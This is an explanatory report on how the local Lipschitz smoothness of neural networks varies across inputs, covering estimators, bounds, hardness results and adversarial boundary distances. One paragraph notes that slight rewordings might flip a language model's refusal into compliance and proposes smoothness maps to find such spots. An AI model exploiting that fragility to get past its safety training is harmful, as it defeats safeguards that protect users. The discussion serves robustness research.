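# How the local smoothness of neural networks varies across inputs, and what it reveals about their failures

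## What is local smoothness, and how can it differ from one input to the next?

The local smoothness of a neural network is how steady its output stays when a particular input changes slightly. It can vary greatly between inputs to the same trained network. For some photographs, no faint change to the pixels noticeably affects the output, while for others a change too small to see can switch the label from one animal to another. Interest in the subject grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. The main tool, the Lipschitz constant, comes from nineteenth-century analysis. Engineers use it to prove that small disturbances cannot change a network's answer, and learning theorists use it to estimate how well a network will do on new data. Both traditionally use one number for the whole network. Measuring smoothness input by input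 might also show where the network is likely to fail.

### Steepness over a region and at a point

A neural network can be treated as a function f that takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns another list, f(x). Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) describe the standard feedforward version in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and, except in the last layer, applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation to every entry. The weights don't change after training, so we can study f like any other function. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

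Steepness is output change per unit of input change. The global Lipschitz constant is its largest value over all pairs of inputs:

L(f) = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖, over all u ≠ v

The double bars stand for length, and "sup" (supremum) for the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. If L(f) is 4, moving an input by 0.1 can never move the output by more than 0.4, whichever input it is. The local Lipschitz constant makes the same comparison inside a stated neighborhood, usually the ball B(x, r) of all inputs within a distance r of x:

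L(f, B(x, r)) = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖, over all u ≠ v in B(x, r)

Local constants also matter because a finite global constant may not exist. Dot-product self-attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models, has no finite global constant, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan note in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), but its constant is finite on any bounded ball.

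Now let the radius r shrink towards zero. Where f has a continuous derivative, the local constant approaches the Jacobian norm. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and its norm is the steepest rate of change in any direction v:

‖J(x)‖ = max ‖J(x)v‖ / ‖v‖, over all v ≠ 0

In Xu and Sivaranjani's numerical experiments, the upper bounds on the local constant converged to the Jacobian norm at the region's center as the region shrank. The Jacobian norm is easy to compute, but Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, caution that it generally cannot support a guarantee. It describes a single point, and the slope nearby may be quite different.

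Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, x), which makes them piecewise linear. Their input space divides into many-sided cells, and within each cell the network is a linear function with one Jacobian. The local constant over a region is therefore the largest Jacobian norm among the cells that the region meets. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) builds an exact algorithm on this fact. The network's steepness is constant within each cell and jumps at the boundaries between cells, where no derivative exists. Luo and colleagues describe the usual substitute at these points, the Clarke gradient, which combines the limits of the gradients at nearby points.

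### A worked example

The function f(x) = tanh(10x) is a network with one neuron, which multiplies x by 10 and applies the activation tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the network's decision is the sign of its output. The slope at x is 10(1 − tanh²(10x)).

The slope is 10 at x = 0 and about 0.00000008 at x = 1. Its average over the interval is about 1. Only about 18% of inputs have a slope above 1, but 95% of the curve's total rise occurs across those inputs. Half of all inputs have a slope below 0.002.

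The global Lipschitz constant of this function is 10, but the function is that steep only in the middle of the interval. The constant implies that a step of 0.05 can change the output by at most 0.5. From x = 0, the real change is 0.46, so the bound is nearly tight. From x = 1, a step of 0.05 towards the center changes the output by about 0.000000007, so the bound is about 70 million times too large. A function that zigzags with slope 10 across the whole interval would have the same constant. Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023), in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, make the same criticism of worst-case measures in general, which do not distinguish a function that oscillates everywhere from one that is smooth over most of the inputs that actually occur.

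A continuous function that rises from −1 to 1 across an interval of length 2 has an average slope of 1, so some steepness is unavoidable. But the rise can happen in different parts of the interval, and those parts may contain many inputs or few.

### What the size of the neighborhood changes

A local constant means little unless the neighborhood is also given. Avant and Morgansen prove that enlarging the set of inputs never lowers the constant. How fast it rises as the neighborhood grows depends on the input at the center. The example shows this for balls of increasing radius around three different centers, with each ball cut off at the ends of the interval.

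| Radius | Center x = 0 | Center x = 0.5 | Center x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking to 0 (Jacobian norm) | 10 | 0.0018 | 0.00000008 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.0000006 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4.2 | 0.00025 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a radius of 1, all three inputs have similar smoothness values because every ball reaches the steep center. With a very small radius, the values differ enormously, but the measurement at x = 0.5 misses the steep region half a unit away. If a study finds little variation in smoothness, that may therefore reflect its choice of radius more than the network.

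The constant can vary less dramatically in trained networks. Splittgerber computed exact constants for a small network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 units, trained on wine quality data. The constant was 3.32 within 0.1 of the origin in every coordinate, 3.61 within 0.2, 4.12 within 0.4 and 4.23 within 1, which was also the global value. The steepest slope in the smallest region was therefore about 78% of the steepest slope anywhere. All four regions were centered on the origin, so these figures don't show how much the constant would differ around other inputs.

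The literature also uses a second convention, and confusing it with the pairwise one above causes errors. Avant and Morgansen hold one end of every comparison fixed at the input of interest, x₀, and take the largest ratio ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖. For tanh(10x) on the ball of radius 1 around x₀ = 1, this anchored constant is 1, because the ratio is largest at x = 0. The pairwise constant on the same ball is 10. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example where the gap is infinite. Its function equals the distance from the origin on the right half of the plane and minus that distance on the left. The anchored constant at the origin is 1 at every radius. But two points on either side of the dividing line can be arbitrarily close while their values stay apart, so the pairwise constant of any ball around the origin is infinite. An anchored constant limits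 how far the output can move from f(x₀), which is enough for many purposes, but it does not limit how sharply the output changes between two other nearby points.

### What the choice of norm changes

The "length" of a list of numbers z can be measured by its p-norm, (|z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives straight-line distance, p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute entries, and letting p go to infinity gives the largest absolute entry. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. If every number changes by 0.01, the change has length 0.01 in the infinity-norm, about 0.55 in the 2-norm, and about 31 in the 1-norm. Radii from papers that use different norms therefore can't be compared directly. Outputs also need a norm, and some authors use a different one for outputs than for inputs.

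The choice of norm can also reverse which of two inputs ranks as smoother. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and one output. Around input A, the output depends on a single coordinate, with slope 20. Around input B, it depends on all 100 coordinates, with slope 1 for each. In the 2-norm, the Jacobian norm is 20 at A and 10 at B, so the network is smoother at B. In the infinity-norm, which lets every coordinate change by the full amount at once, it is 20 at A and 100 at B, so the network is smoother at A. Both rankings are correct, but they concern different kinds of disturbance, one concentrated and one diffuse.

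### The average slope in place of the maximum

Learning theory gives a reason to care about typical steepness as well as the worst case. A generalization bound limits the gap between a model's error on its training sample and its error on new inputs from the same source. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that this bound usually grows with the flexibility of the family of candidate functions, which grows with the largest Lipschitz constant in the family. A single steep spot can set that constant and so loosen the guarantee for all inputs.

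In *Functions with average smoothness*, Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2024) propose measuring a function's complexity by the local slope at each input, averaged over the input distribution. They prove bounds that use this average in place of the Lipschitz constant, so steep regions that inputs rarely reach have little effect on the guarantee.

Their slope is not the derivative. It is the steepest straight line from x to any other point of the curve, however far away:

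Λ(x) = sup |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|, over all y ≠ x

For tanh(10x), this gives about 1.7 at x = 1, where the derivative is almost zero, because a line from there to the far side of the steep middle section is still fairly steep. Their bounds use the average of Λ over the interval, which is about 3.9, rather than the average derivative of 1 or the maximum of 10.

The gap between the maximum slope and the average of Λ grows as the steep region narrows. A function with two plateaus at heights 0 and 1, joined by a straight ramp of width 2γ in the middle of the same interval, has a maximum slope of 1/(2γ), while its average of Λ grows only like the logarithm of 1/γ. For γ = 0.001, the maximum slope is 500 and the average of Λ is roughly 6.7.

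Hanneke and colleagues later derived sharper bounds than the original ones, which they called far from optimal, and proved the new bounds tight up to logarithmic factors when the labels are free of noise. Under these bounds, a learner needs a sample of the order of Λ̄ᵈ / ε^(d+1) to bring the error below ε, where Λ̄ is the average slope and d the dimension of the input space. In one dimension, replacing 500 by 6.7 cuts the required sample about 75-fold. *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski, 2023) extended the theory to noisy labels, with an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the sample size, where the earlier one took exponential time. In practice the true distribution of inputs is unknown, but the average slope computed among the sampled points alone will, with high probability, not greatly exceed the true average.

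These results are more useful for justifying an idea than for calculating numbers for real networks. The required sample size grows exponentially with the input dimension d, so with thousands of dimensions it is impractically large unless the data occupy a much simpler set. The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs to tanh(10x) all came from between −0.1 and 0.1, its average derivative would be 7.6 instead of 1, even though the function would be the same. Out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, can fall on the steep part far more often than the training inputs did.

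An average also hides variation, just as a maximum does. The line f(x) = x and tanh(10x) have the same average slope of 1 on this interval, but only the line has a slope of 1 everywhere. To tell them apart, we need the individual values. A smoothness map records a local smoothness measurement for each input in a set, so that we can compare inputs and groups of inputs.

### Margins and distances

For a classifier it often matters less how fast the scores change than whether the decision does. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two top classes tie. Closeness to it has two measures, one in the output and one in the input. The margin is the gap between the top class's score and the runner-up's:

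m(x) = f_top(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than the top one

The boundary distance is the length of the smallest input change δ that alters the decision:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ for which x + δ gets a different top class

Luo and colleagues call these the class (or logit) margin and the input margin. They measure the class margin from the true class, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. The version above doesn't use the label, so it cannot by itself reveal an error.

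In the running example, tanh(10x) can be read as the positive class's score minus the negative class's. The margin is then |tanh(10x)|, the boundary is at x = 0, and the boundary distance is |x|. The margins at x = 0.3 and x = 1 are almost equal (0.995 and 1.000), but the second input is more than three times as far from the boundary.

For a large network nobody can usually compute the boundary distance exactly, and researchers work with a number on either side of it. A certified radius is a distance within which someone has proved that the decision does not change; one way to get it is to divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant of the margin. An attack is a search for a small change that does alter the decision, and any change it finds is at least as long as the smallest one. Hence, for the same input and the same norm:

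certified radius ≤ boundary distance ≤ distance found by an attack

At x = 1, dividing the margin by the global constant of 10 certifies a radius of 0.1, but the true distance to the boundary is 1. A crude attack that moves left in steps of 0.3 first reaches a point with the opposite sign at −0.2, which gives a distance of 1.2. At x = 0.3, the same certificate again gives about 0.1, although the true distance is only 0.3. Two inputs can thus have equal certified radii and very unequal boundary distances. Inputs at equal distances from the boundary can also get different certified radii or attack distances, because a proof method or search may work better on one input than on another. A map of these measurements therefore reflects differences in the tools as well as differences in the network.

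### Smoothness, correctness and confidence

The smoothness, correctness and confidence of a prediction are easily confused. Smoothness describes how the output changes near the input. Correctness is whether the prediction matches the true answer, which can't be determined by inspecting f alone. Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to its top class. It is normally computed from the scores, so a top score far above the others means high confidence.

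Suppose that in the example the true answer switches from negative to positive at x = 0.3, while the network still switches at 0. At x = 0.25 the network is smooth (slope 0.27) and confident (margin 0.99), but its answer is wrong. At x = −0.02 its answer is right, although the slope is 9.6 and the margin only 0.2. Whether errors in real networks are still more common where the slope is steep is an empirical question.

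In this example, the slope equals 10(1 − m²), so low smoothness and a small margin always occur together, but this isn't true of functions in general. The function 5 + sin(50x) has slopes of up to 50, yet its output never falls below 4, so its decision never changes. The function 0.001x is almost flat, but at x = 0.01 its boundary is only 0.01 away. Slopes also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 multiplies every slope and margin by 100 and raises its confidence, without changing any decision or boundary distance. Comparing raw slopes between two models is therefore risky, though slopes at different inputs to one model at least share a scale.

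Aligned behavior is behavior that developers deliberately trained into a model, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Developers can train on only a sample of the requests a model will receive, so the behavior has to carry over to new wordings and unfamiliar situations. Where small changes in the input change the output sharply, a slight rewording might turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. A map of local smoothness might identify such places before anyone encounters them.

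## How is a local Lipschitz constant estimated or bounded?

No method can find a local Lipschitz constant by checking every pair of inputs in a neighborhood. Measuring the slope at a few points gives a lower bound, since the function may be steeper elsewhere. Analyzing the whole neighborhood at once gives an upper bound, though often a very loose one. Exact methods exist, but they work only on small networks.

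### An example to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

The first unit is active when x₁ + x₂ is positive, and the second when x₁ − x₂ is positive. The two diagonal lines through the origin therefore cut the plane into four quarters, and f is linear in each.

| Quarter of the plane | Active units | f | Gradient | Gradient norm (2-norm) |
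|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both | 2x₂ | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Top | First | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | √2 |
| Bottom | Second | x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 1) | √2 |
| Left | Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The exact global Lipschitz constant is 2, but the function has that slope in only a quarter of the plane. The constant is 41% too high at the top and bottom, and the function is flat on the left.

The local constant depends on which quarters of the plane the ball touches. Around the point (−1, 0), it is 0 for radii up to 0.71, √2 for radii between 0.71 and 1, and 2 for larger radii. Two hidden units have only four on-off patterns, so we can check them all. A network with k hidden units can have up to 2ᵏ, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

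### Slopes at single points

The local measurement that takes the least computation is the norm of the Jacobian at the input. If the function has a single output, such as the margin between two classes, one pass of backpropagation (the procedure that computes derivatives during training) gives the whole gradient. The Jacobian grows with the number of outputs, and for a classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input numbers, it has about 150 million entries.

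Power iteration finds the norm of the Jacobian J without computing the full matrix. It starts from a random direction v, computes Jv and then Jᵀ(Jv), rescales the result to length 1, and repeats with that as the new v. Each round turns v towards the direction that the network stretches most, and ‖Jv‖ rises towards the norm. A round takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. Stopping early slightly underestimates the norm.

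The Jacobian norm at an input is a lower bound on the local constant of every neighborhood around it. However, the computed Jacobian can be wrong at the borders between linear cells. For example, Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write the identity function as 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x). PyTorch computes its slope at x = 0 as 2, although the true slope is 1. They also prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this problem.

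One can estimate the Lipschitz constant over a neighborhood by computing the gradient norm at many random points and keeping the largest. This is still a lower bound, and a poor one if the steepest part is small. In the example, the steep right quarter fills only about 1/390 of the ball of radius 1.1 around (−1, 0), so 100 random points miss it 77% of the time, and the estimate is then √2 instead of 2.

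Searching a grid for the largest Jacobian norm becomes less reliable as the number of input dimensions grows. Splittgerber evaluated the norm at 5 million grid points for two small networks with 11 inputs each, which amounts to only about four points along each axis. The largest value found was 1.68 for one network, close to the true constant of 1.74, but 1.63 for the other, whose true constant was 4.23.

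Gradient ascent moves the input towards larger gradient norms instead of sampling random points. Luo and colleagues used it to check the constants of common activations, and confirmed that softmax has a constant of 1/2 and the sigmoid 1/4, where earlier papers had given 1 for both. The method suits smooth functions. In a ReLU network, the gradient norm is constant within each cell, so its derivative is zero and the search cannot move. In the example, it would stay at (−1, 0). A search can instead move two points to maximize the ratio of output change to input change between them, which also gives a lower bound.

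### CLEVER and the argument over masked gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a correction for the steep points that sampling misses. Their score, CLEVER, concerns the margin between the predicted class c and another class j, g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). The procedure draws batches of random points from a ball of radius R around the input, computes the norm of g's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value in each batch. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these batch maxima should roughly follow a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper end. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* describes the final step, which is to fit the curve and take its upper end as the estimate L̂ of the local constant. The score is then an estimated safe radius:

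score = min( g(x₀) / L̂, R )

If input changes are measured in the p-norm, the gradient must be measured in the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, if input changes are measured in the infinity-norm, the gradient is measured in the 1-norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The fitted value can be too high or too low. Jordan and Dimakis compared it with exact constants on small networks. On average, it was 37% too low for networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and 28% too high for networks trained on synthetic data. An estimate that is 37% too low makes the radius almost 60% too large.

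In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a case where CLEVER fails. He put a staircase function, which rounds each input number to one of a few hundred levels, in front of an ordinary, fragile classifier. The classifier works almost as before, but its gradient is zero except at the jumps. CLEVER's random sample points practically never land there, so it rates the classifier as perfectly robust.

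A true staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory would not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the network has one input and the ramps take up a millionth of each step, the slope on a ramp is a million times the original classifier's slope. Yet 204,800 random samples, the number a later CLEVER experiment took per score, would all miss the ramps about 81% of the time. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can also hide gradients, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

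Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore compute gradients as if the staircase function left the input unchanged. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses raw class scores, which don't saturate as probabilities do, and that with many random samples, some are likely to fall outside small regions where gradients are masked.

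The workaround for gradient masking was tested on DenseNet, a 121-layer image classifier, with 100 photographs. Cutting the color depth from 8 bits to 3 masks the gradient, but with the workaround this no longer inflated the score. The average score against the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115.

The workaround handles only masking that the user knows about. It also changes what CLEVER estimates, because CLEVER now uses the gradient of the network without the staircase, and the full function may have a far larger Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow's more general point still holds, because Jordan and Dimakis found errors in both directions on networks with no masking defense.

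The reply also introduced a version for smooth activations that uses curvature. If the slope at the input is b and the curvature nearby is at most a, the slope at distance r is at most b + ar. On a 7-layer network, this version gave the larger score for 82% of images when the other class was the runner-up, but for only 24% when it was a random class. It also relies on sampling, to estimate the maximum curvature, so it offers no firmer guarantee.

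### Upper bounds from the weights

The constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the constants of its links. ReLU has a constant of 1, so for a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_N:

L(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖

Computing this product takes almost no time. In the hand-worked example, both matrices have a 2-norm of √2, so the product is 2, which equals the true constant. In the infinity-norm, both matrices have norm 2, so the product is 4, although the true constant is still 2.

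The product of the layers' constants is usually a looser bound for trained networks. Splittgerber trained 20 small ReLU networks to compute the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The networks' exact constants averaged 1.15, while their layer products averaged 3.12. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) calculated the products for the convolutional layers of two older image classifiers, and got about 2,510 for AlexNet and 10 trillion for GoogLeNet. They explain that the product is loose because the direction a layer stretches most is often one the previous layer cannot produce, and because ReLU and pooling operations tend to shrink distances. The product is also the same for every input, so it cannot show how smoothness varies across inputs.

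LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets a tighter bound by considering all layers together. Xu and Sivaranjani restate it as follows. Take any two inputs. For one neuron, let Δv be the difference between the values that enter its activation, and Δz the difference between the values that leave it. If the activation's slope always lies between α and β (0 and 1 for ReLU), then:

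(Δz − αΔv)(Δz − βΔv) ≤ 0

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight and adds the results. If the sum implies that ‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² / F, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output, then √(1/F) is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding the weights that maximize F is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices. The matrix has rows for every hidden neuron, and the computation required grows steeply with depth.

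LipSDP's upper bound can be very close to the exact constant. On a ReLU network for the abalone dataset, Splittgerber got 11.22 from LipSDP against an exact constant of 11.21, but on a network of the same shape with a sorting activation, it gave 8.83 against 4.49. In two other cases, LipSDP's "network" variant returned less than the exact constant (1.30 against 1.74, and 5,895 against 10,802). An upper bound can't be lower than the true value, so either that variant's theory or its numerical solution had failed. Xu and Sivaranjani describe only the other two variants.

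LipSDP's bound is global, and Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local makes it local by narrowing the slope bounds α and β for each neuron. It works out what values each neuron can receive while the input stays inside a given ball. A ReLU has slope 0 throughout the ball if it receives only negative values there, and slope 1 if it receives only positive values. In the hand-worked example, the first unit stays on and the second stays off in the ball of radius 0.5 around (0, 1). Removing the second unit from the calculation lowers the bound from 2 to √2, the exact local Lipschitz constant.

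The algorithm also breaks the large program into small ones and solves them layer by layer, using a matrix to carry the necessary information from each layer to the next. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to depth. A faster but looser version replaces the small programs with explicit formulas. Both versions give strict upper bounds in the 2-norm for standard feedforward networks.

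### Bounding the Jacobian directly

Another family of methods bounds the entries of the Jacobian. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) start with a box of inputs (a ball in the infinity-norm) and bound the input to each unit over that box. Units whose input cannot change sign have a known slope of 0 or 1, and the others may have any slope in between. The method then applies the chain rule backwards from the output, replacing each nonlinear step with linear upper and lower bounds, to get an upper bound on the norm of the Clarke Jacobian, the matrix version of the Clarke gradient.

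The example shows why linear bounds help. In the box around (0, 1) with half-width 0.6, both units can switch, so their slopes a and b can each range from 0 to 1. The gradient is (a − b, a + b), and the infinity-norm constant is the largest possible value of |a − b| + |a + b|.

Interval arithmetic treats the two entries separately. The first can reach 1 and the second 2, which gives a bound of 3. The true maximum is 2, because the entries cannot both reach their limits at once.

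Splitting the problem by the state of the first unit removes the error. If the unit is on, a is 1 and the gradient is (1 − b, 1 + b). Linear bounds keep track of the b that both entries share, so it cancels in the sum and leaves exactly 2. Interval arithmetic would still give 3 here because it bounds each entry separately. If the unit is off, the gradient is (−b, b) and the sum is at most 2. Shi and colleagues can repeat such splits for as long as time allows, a procedure known as branch and bound.

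Two older methods, Fast-Lip and RecurJac, also bound the Jacobian quickly but use looser approximations. Shi and colleagues prove that RecurJac is a special case of their method. In their experiments, the method's bounds were comparable to exact values on tiny models and tighter than those of earlier fast methods on larger ones. The method also ran on practical convolutional networks that earlier local methods could not handle.

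### Exact search and hardness

Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, LipMIP, assigns each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable and writes the network's output and gradient as linear constraints on these variables. A standard mixed-integer program solver then searches for the pattern of 0s and 1s with the largest gradient norm. For networks with 60 hidden units, this took 69 seconds per region on average, with wide variation. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

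Splittgerber's ExLipBaB works with any p-norm and any piecewise linear activation. It keeps a list of regions, each with an upper bound on the slope inside it. At each step, it splits the region with the highest bound by fixing the state of one more unit. It discards a region once its upper bound falls below a slope already found elsewhere. When the search finishes, the highest remaining bound is the exact constant. If the search stops early, the constant lies between the best lower and upper bounds found so far.

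For the wine-quality network from the previous section, which uses a sorting activation, the run time rises much faster than the constant as the region grows:

| Half-width of the box around the origin | Exact constant | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 seconds |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 seconds |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 seconds |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 seconds |
| Unlimited (global) | 4.23 | 377 seconds |

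Increasing the half-width from 0.1 to 0.4 raised the constant by 24% and the run time 27-fold. On a ReLU network of the same shape, the global search had not converged after 12 hours. A run on another ReLU network, with 44 hidden units and bike-sharing data, took almost 11 hours.

Such run times are consistent with theory. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the global 2-norm constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, so an algorithm that was fast on every network would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the constant is hard in the 1-norm or infinity-norm. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, which is a widely held conjecture about how hard logical puzzles are, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true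 constant for any c above 0, where d is the length of the network's description. Their proof links the problem to finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined, which is among the hardest problems to approximate.

For example, if d is a billion and c is 0.1, the factor is more than 100 million, so no fast method can guarantee useful accuracy on every large network. This is a worst-case limit, and some method might still do well on the networks that people actually train. The local constant can also be easy to compute in a very small ball. If no unit can switch inside the ball, the constant equals the Jacobian norm. The computation gets harder as the radius grows and more units can switch, because a few hundred of them already have more possible patterns than any computer could list.

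### How much the values differ between inputs

Zou and colleagues measured AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, at 500 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they removed the inactive units, multiplied the remaining weight matrices together and took the norm. They called the result a local Lipschitz constant, but in this report's terms it is the Jacobian norm, with the last convolutional layer as the output. The values ranged from about 0.2 to 1.44, a roughly sevenfold difference. The layer product was more than 1,700 times the largest value.

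A separate histogram shows just one class, the tench, a freshwater fish. The 50 tench images covered about the same range as all 500 images, so much of the variation must lie within classes. One class is not enough to tell whether some classes are smoother than others. Fifty images of random noise had much lower slopes, with less spread, so a low slope does not show that the network recognizes an image.

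The function was steep only very close to each image. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the ratio of output change to input change never exceeded 0.0073, about 1/200 of the steepest local value. Comparing pairs of data points is therefore a poor way to estimate a Lipschitz constant.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared lower and upper bounds again on a much larger scale. Their lower bound was the largest Jacobian norm among the sampled training images, and their upper bound was the layer product. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Any excess in the layer bounds multiplies with depth, so in a plain chain of 50 layers, a factor of 6.3 per layer would be enough to produce that gap. For a vision transformer, they could report only the lower bound because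 attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant.

Two experiments tested which bound was closer to the true Lipschitz constant. The first used a million blends of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms on the smaller ResNet18. The blends had higher norms than ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. The second used a classifier trained on a toy problem with two inputs, where dense sampling is feasible. The lower bound from the training points was 135.8, a million points spread over the whole input space gave 144.2, and the upper bound from the layer product was 389.1. The classifier was steepest near the decision boundary, and the training points lay close enough to the boundary to capture most of that steepness.

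This is good evidence that slopes near the data are far below the upper bound. It is weaker evidence about the true maximum, because blending images is still sampling. Splittgerber's estimate from 5 million grid points was only 39% of the true constant for one network with 11 inputs, and a photograph supplies more than 100,000.

### Which methods can rank thousands of inputs

A smoothness map needs a separate value for each input, at a price that allows thousands of them. Jordan and Dimakis timed several methods on the networks that tell 1s from 7s, using boxes of size 0.1 in the infinity-norm:

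| Method | Type of result | Time per region | Average error | Separate value for each input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of many random gradients | Lower bound | 0.33 seconds | −42% | Yes |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 20.6 seconds | −37% | Yes |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | 0.002 seconds | +63% | Yes |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 seconds | +114% | No |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | Under 0.001 seconds | +213% | No |
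| LipMIP | Exact | 69.2 seconds | 0 | Yes |

At these speeds, 10,000 inputs to networks with only 60 hidden units would take 20 seconds with Fast-Lip, about an hour with random gradients, 57 hours with CLEVER and 8 days with LipMIP. The errors also depend on the region. When Jordan and Dimakis used networks with 10 inputs and took the whole unit cube as the region, Fast-Lip's error rose to 388%, while LipSDP's was 39%.

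For large networks, the Jacobian norm is the practical choice. Khromov and Singh computed it for ResNet18 on all of ImageNet. They estimate that computing the full Jacobians for ResNet50 at all 1.2 million images takes nearly as much compute as training the network once. Power iteration, or the gradient of a single margin, takes considerably less. CLEVER is feasible for a few hundred inputs at most, since the DenseNet experiment needed 204,800 gradients for each image and each target class.

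An inaccurate estimator can still rank inputs correctly if its error is similar for all of them. Upper bounds from Jacobian propagation don't reliably meet this condition because they loosen as more units become able to switch. An input may therefore rank as steep only because many units are close to switching there. Sampling, by contrast, ranks inputs too low when their steep region is small. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the estimators' absolute errors grew during training, so it is risky to compare a network at different stages of training.

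If the lower bound at one input exceeds the upper bound at another, the first neighborhood certainly has the larger local Lipschitz constant. On small networks and small boxes, this test can rank many pairs of inputs. On networks the size of ResNet50, a ranking usually has to rely on Jacobian norms or sampled gradients alone. Such a ranking compares slopes only at the sampled points and may miss steeper slopes nearby.

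## How far is an input from the decision boundary, and how unequal are these distances?

Boundary distance does not depend on the scale of a network's scores, so it is easier to compare between models than a slope is, but it is hard to compute. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that even deciding whether a ReLU classifier changes its answer within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. Researchers instead search for a small change to the input that alters the decision, and record its length.

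### From a margin to a distance

Let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the gap between the score of the predicted class c and that of another class j. For a small change δ, the gap is roughly linear:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ

A change of length t lowers the right-hand side by at most t‖∇g(x)‖, and it does so when it points directly against the gradient. The right-hand side therefore first reaches zero at

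t = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

To first order, the distance from an input to the boundary with class j is the gap between the predicted class's score and class j's score, divided by the norm of that gap's gradient. The smallest of these estimates over all other classes is the estimated distance to the classifier's decision boundary. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, if the second-highest class has a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 2, its estimated distance is 0.5, while a class with a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 10 has an estimated distance of only 0.2.

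The estimate is exact for a linear classifier but can be too low or too high for others. If g(x) = x² − 1 and the input is 3, the estimate is 8/6, or about 1.33, but the boundary is 2 away. For the earlier example tanh(10x), the estimate at x = 0.3 is about 10.1, but the boundary is 0.3 away. The estimate is too high because the curve is nearly flat at that input and the linear approximation uses the same small slope everywhere.

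DeepFool, an attack that Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2016, repeats this calculation. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that DeepFool applies the exact formula for a linear classifier to a new linear approximation at each step. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for many classes. At the current point, DeepFool computes the first-order estimate for every other class and moves to the nearest of the approximate boundaries. It repeats this until the label changes, then returns the sum of all the steps as the change to the input.

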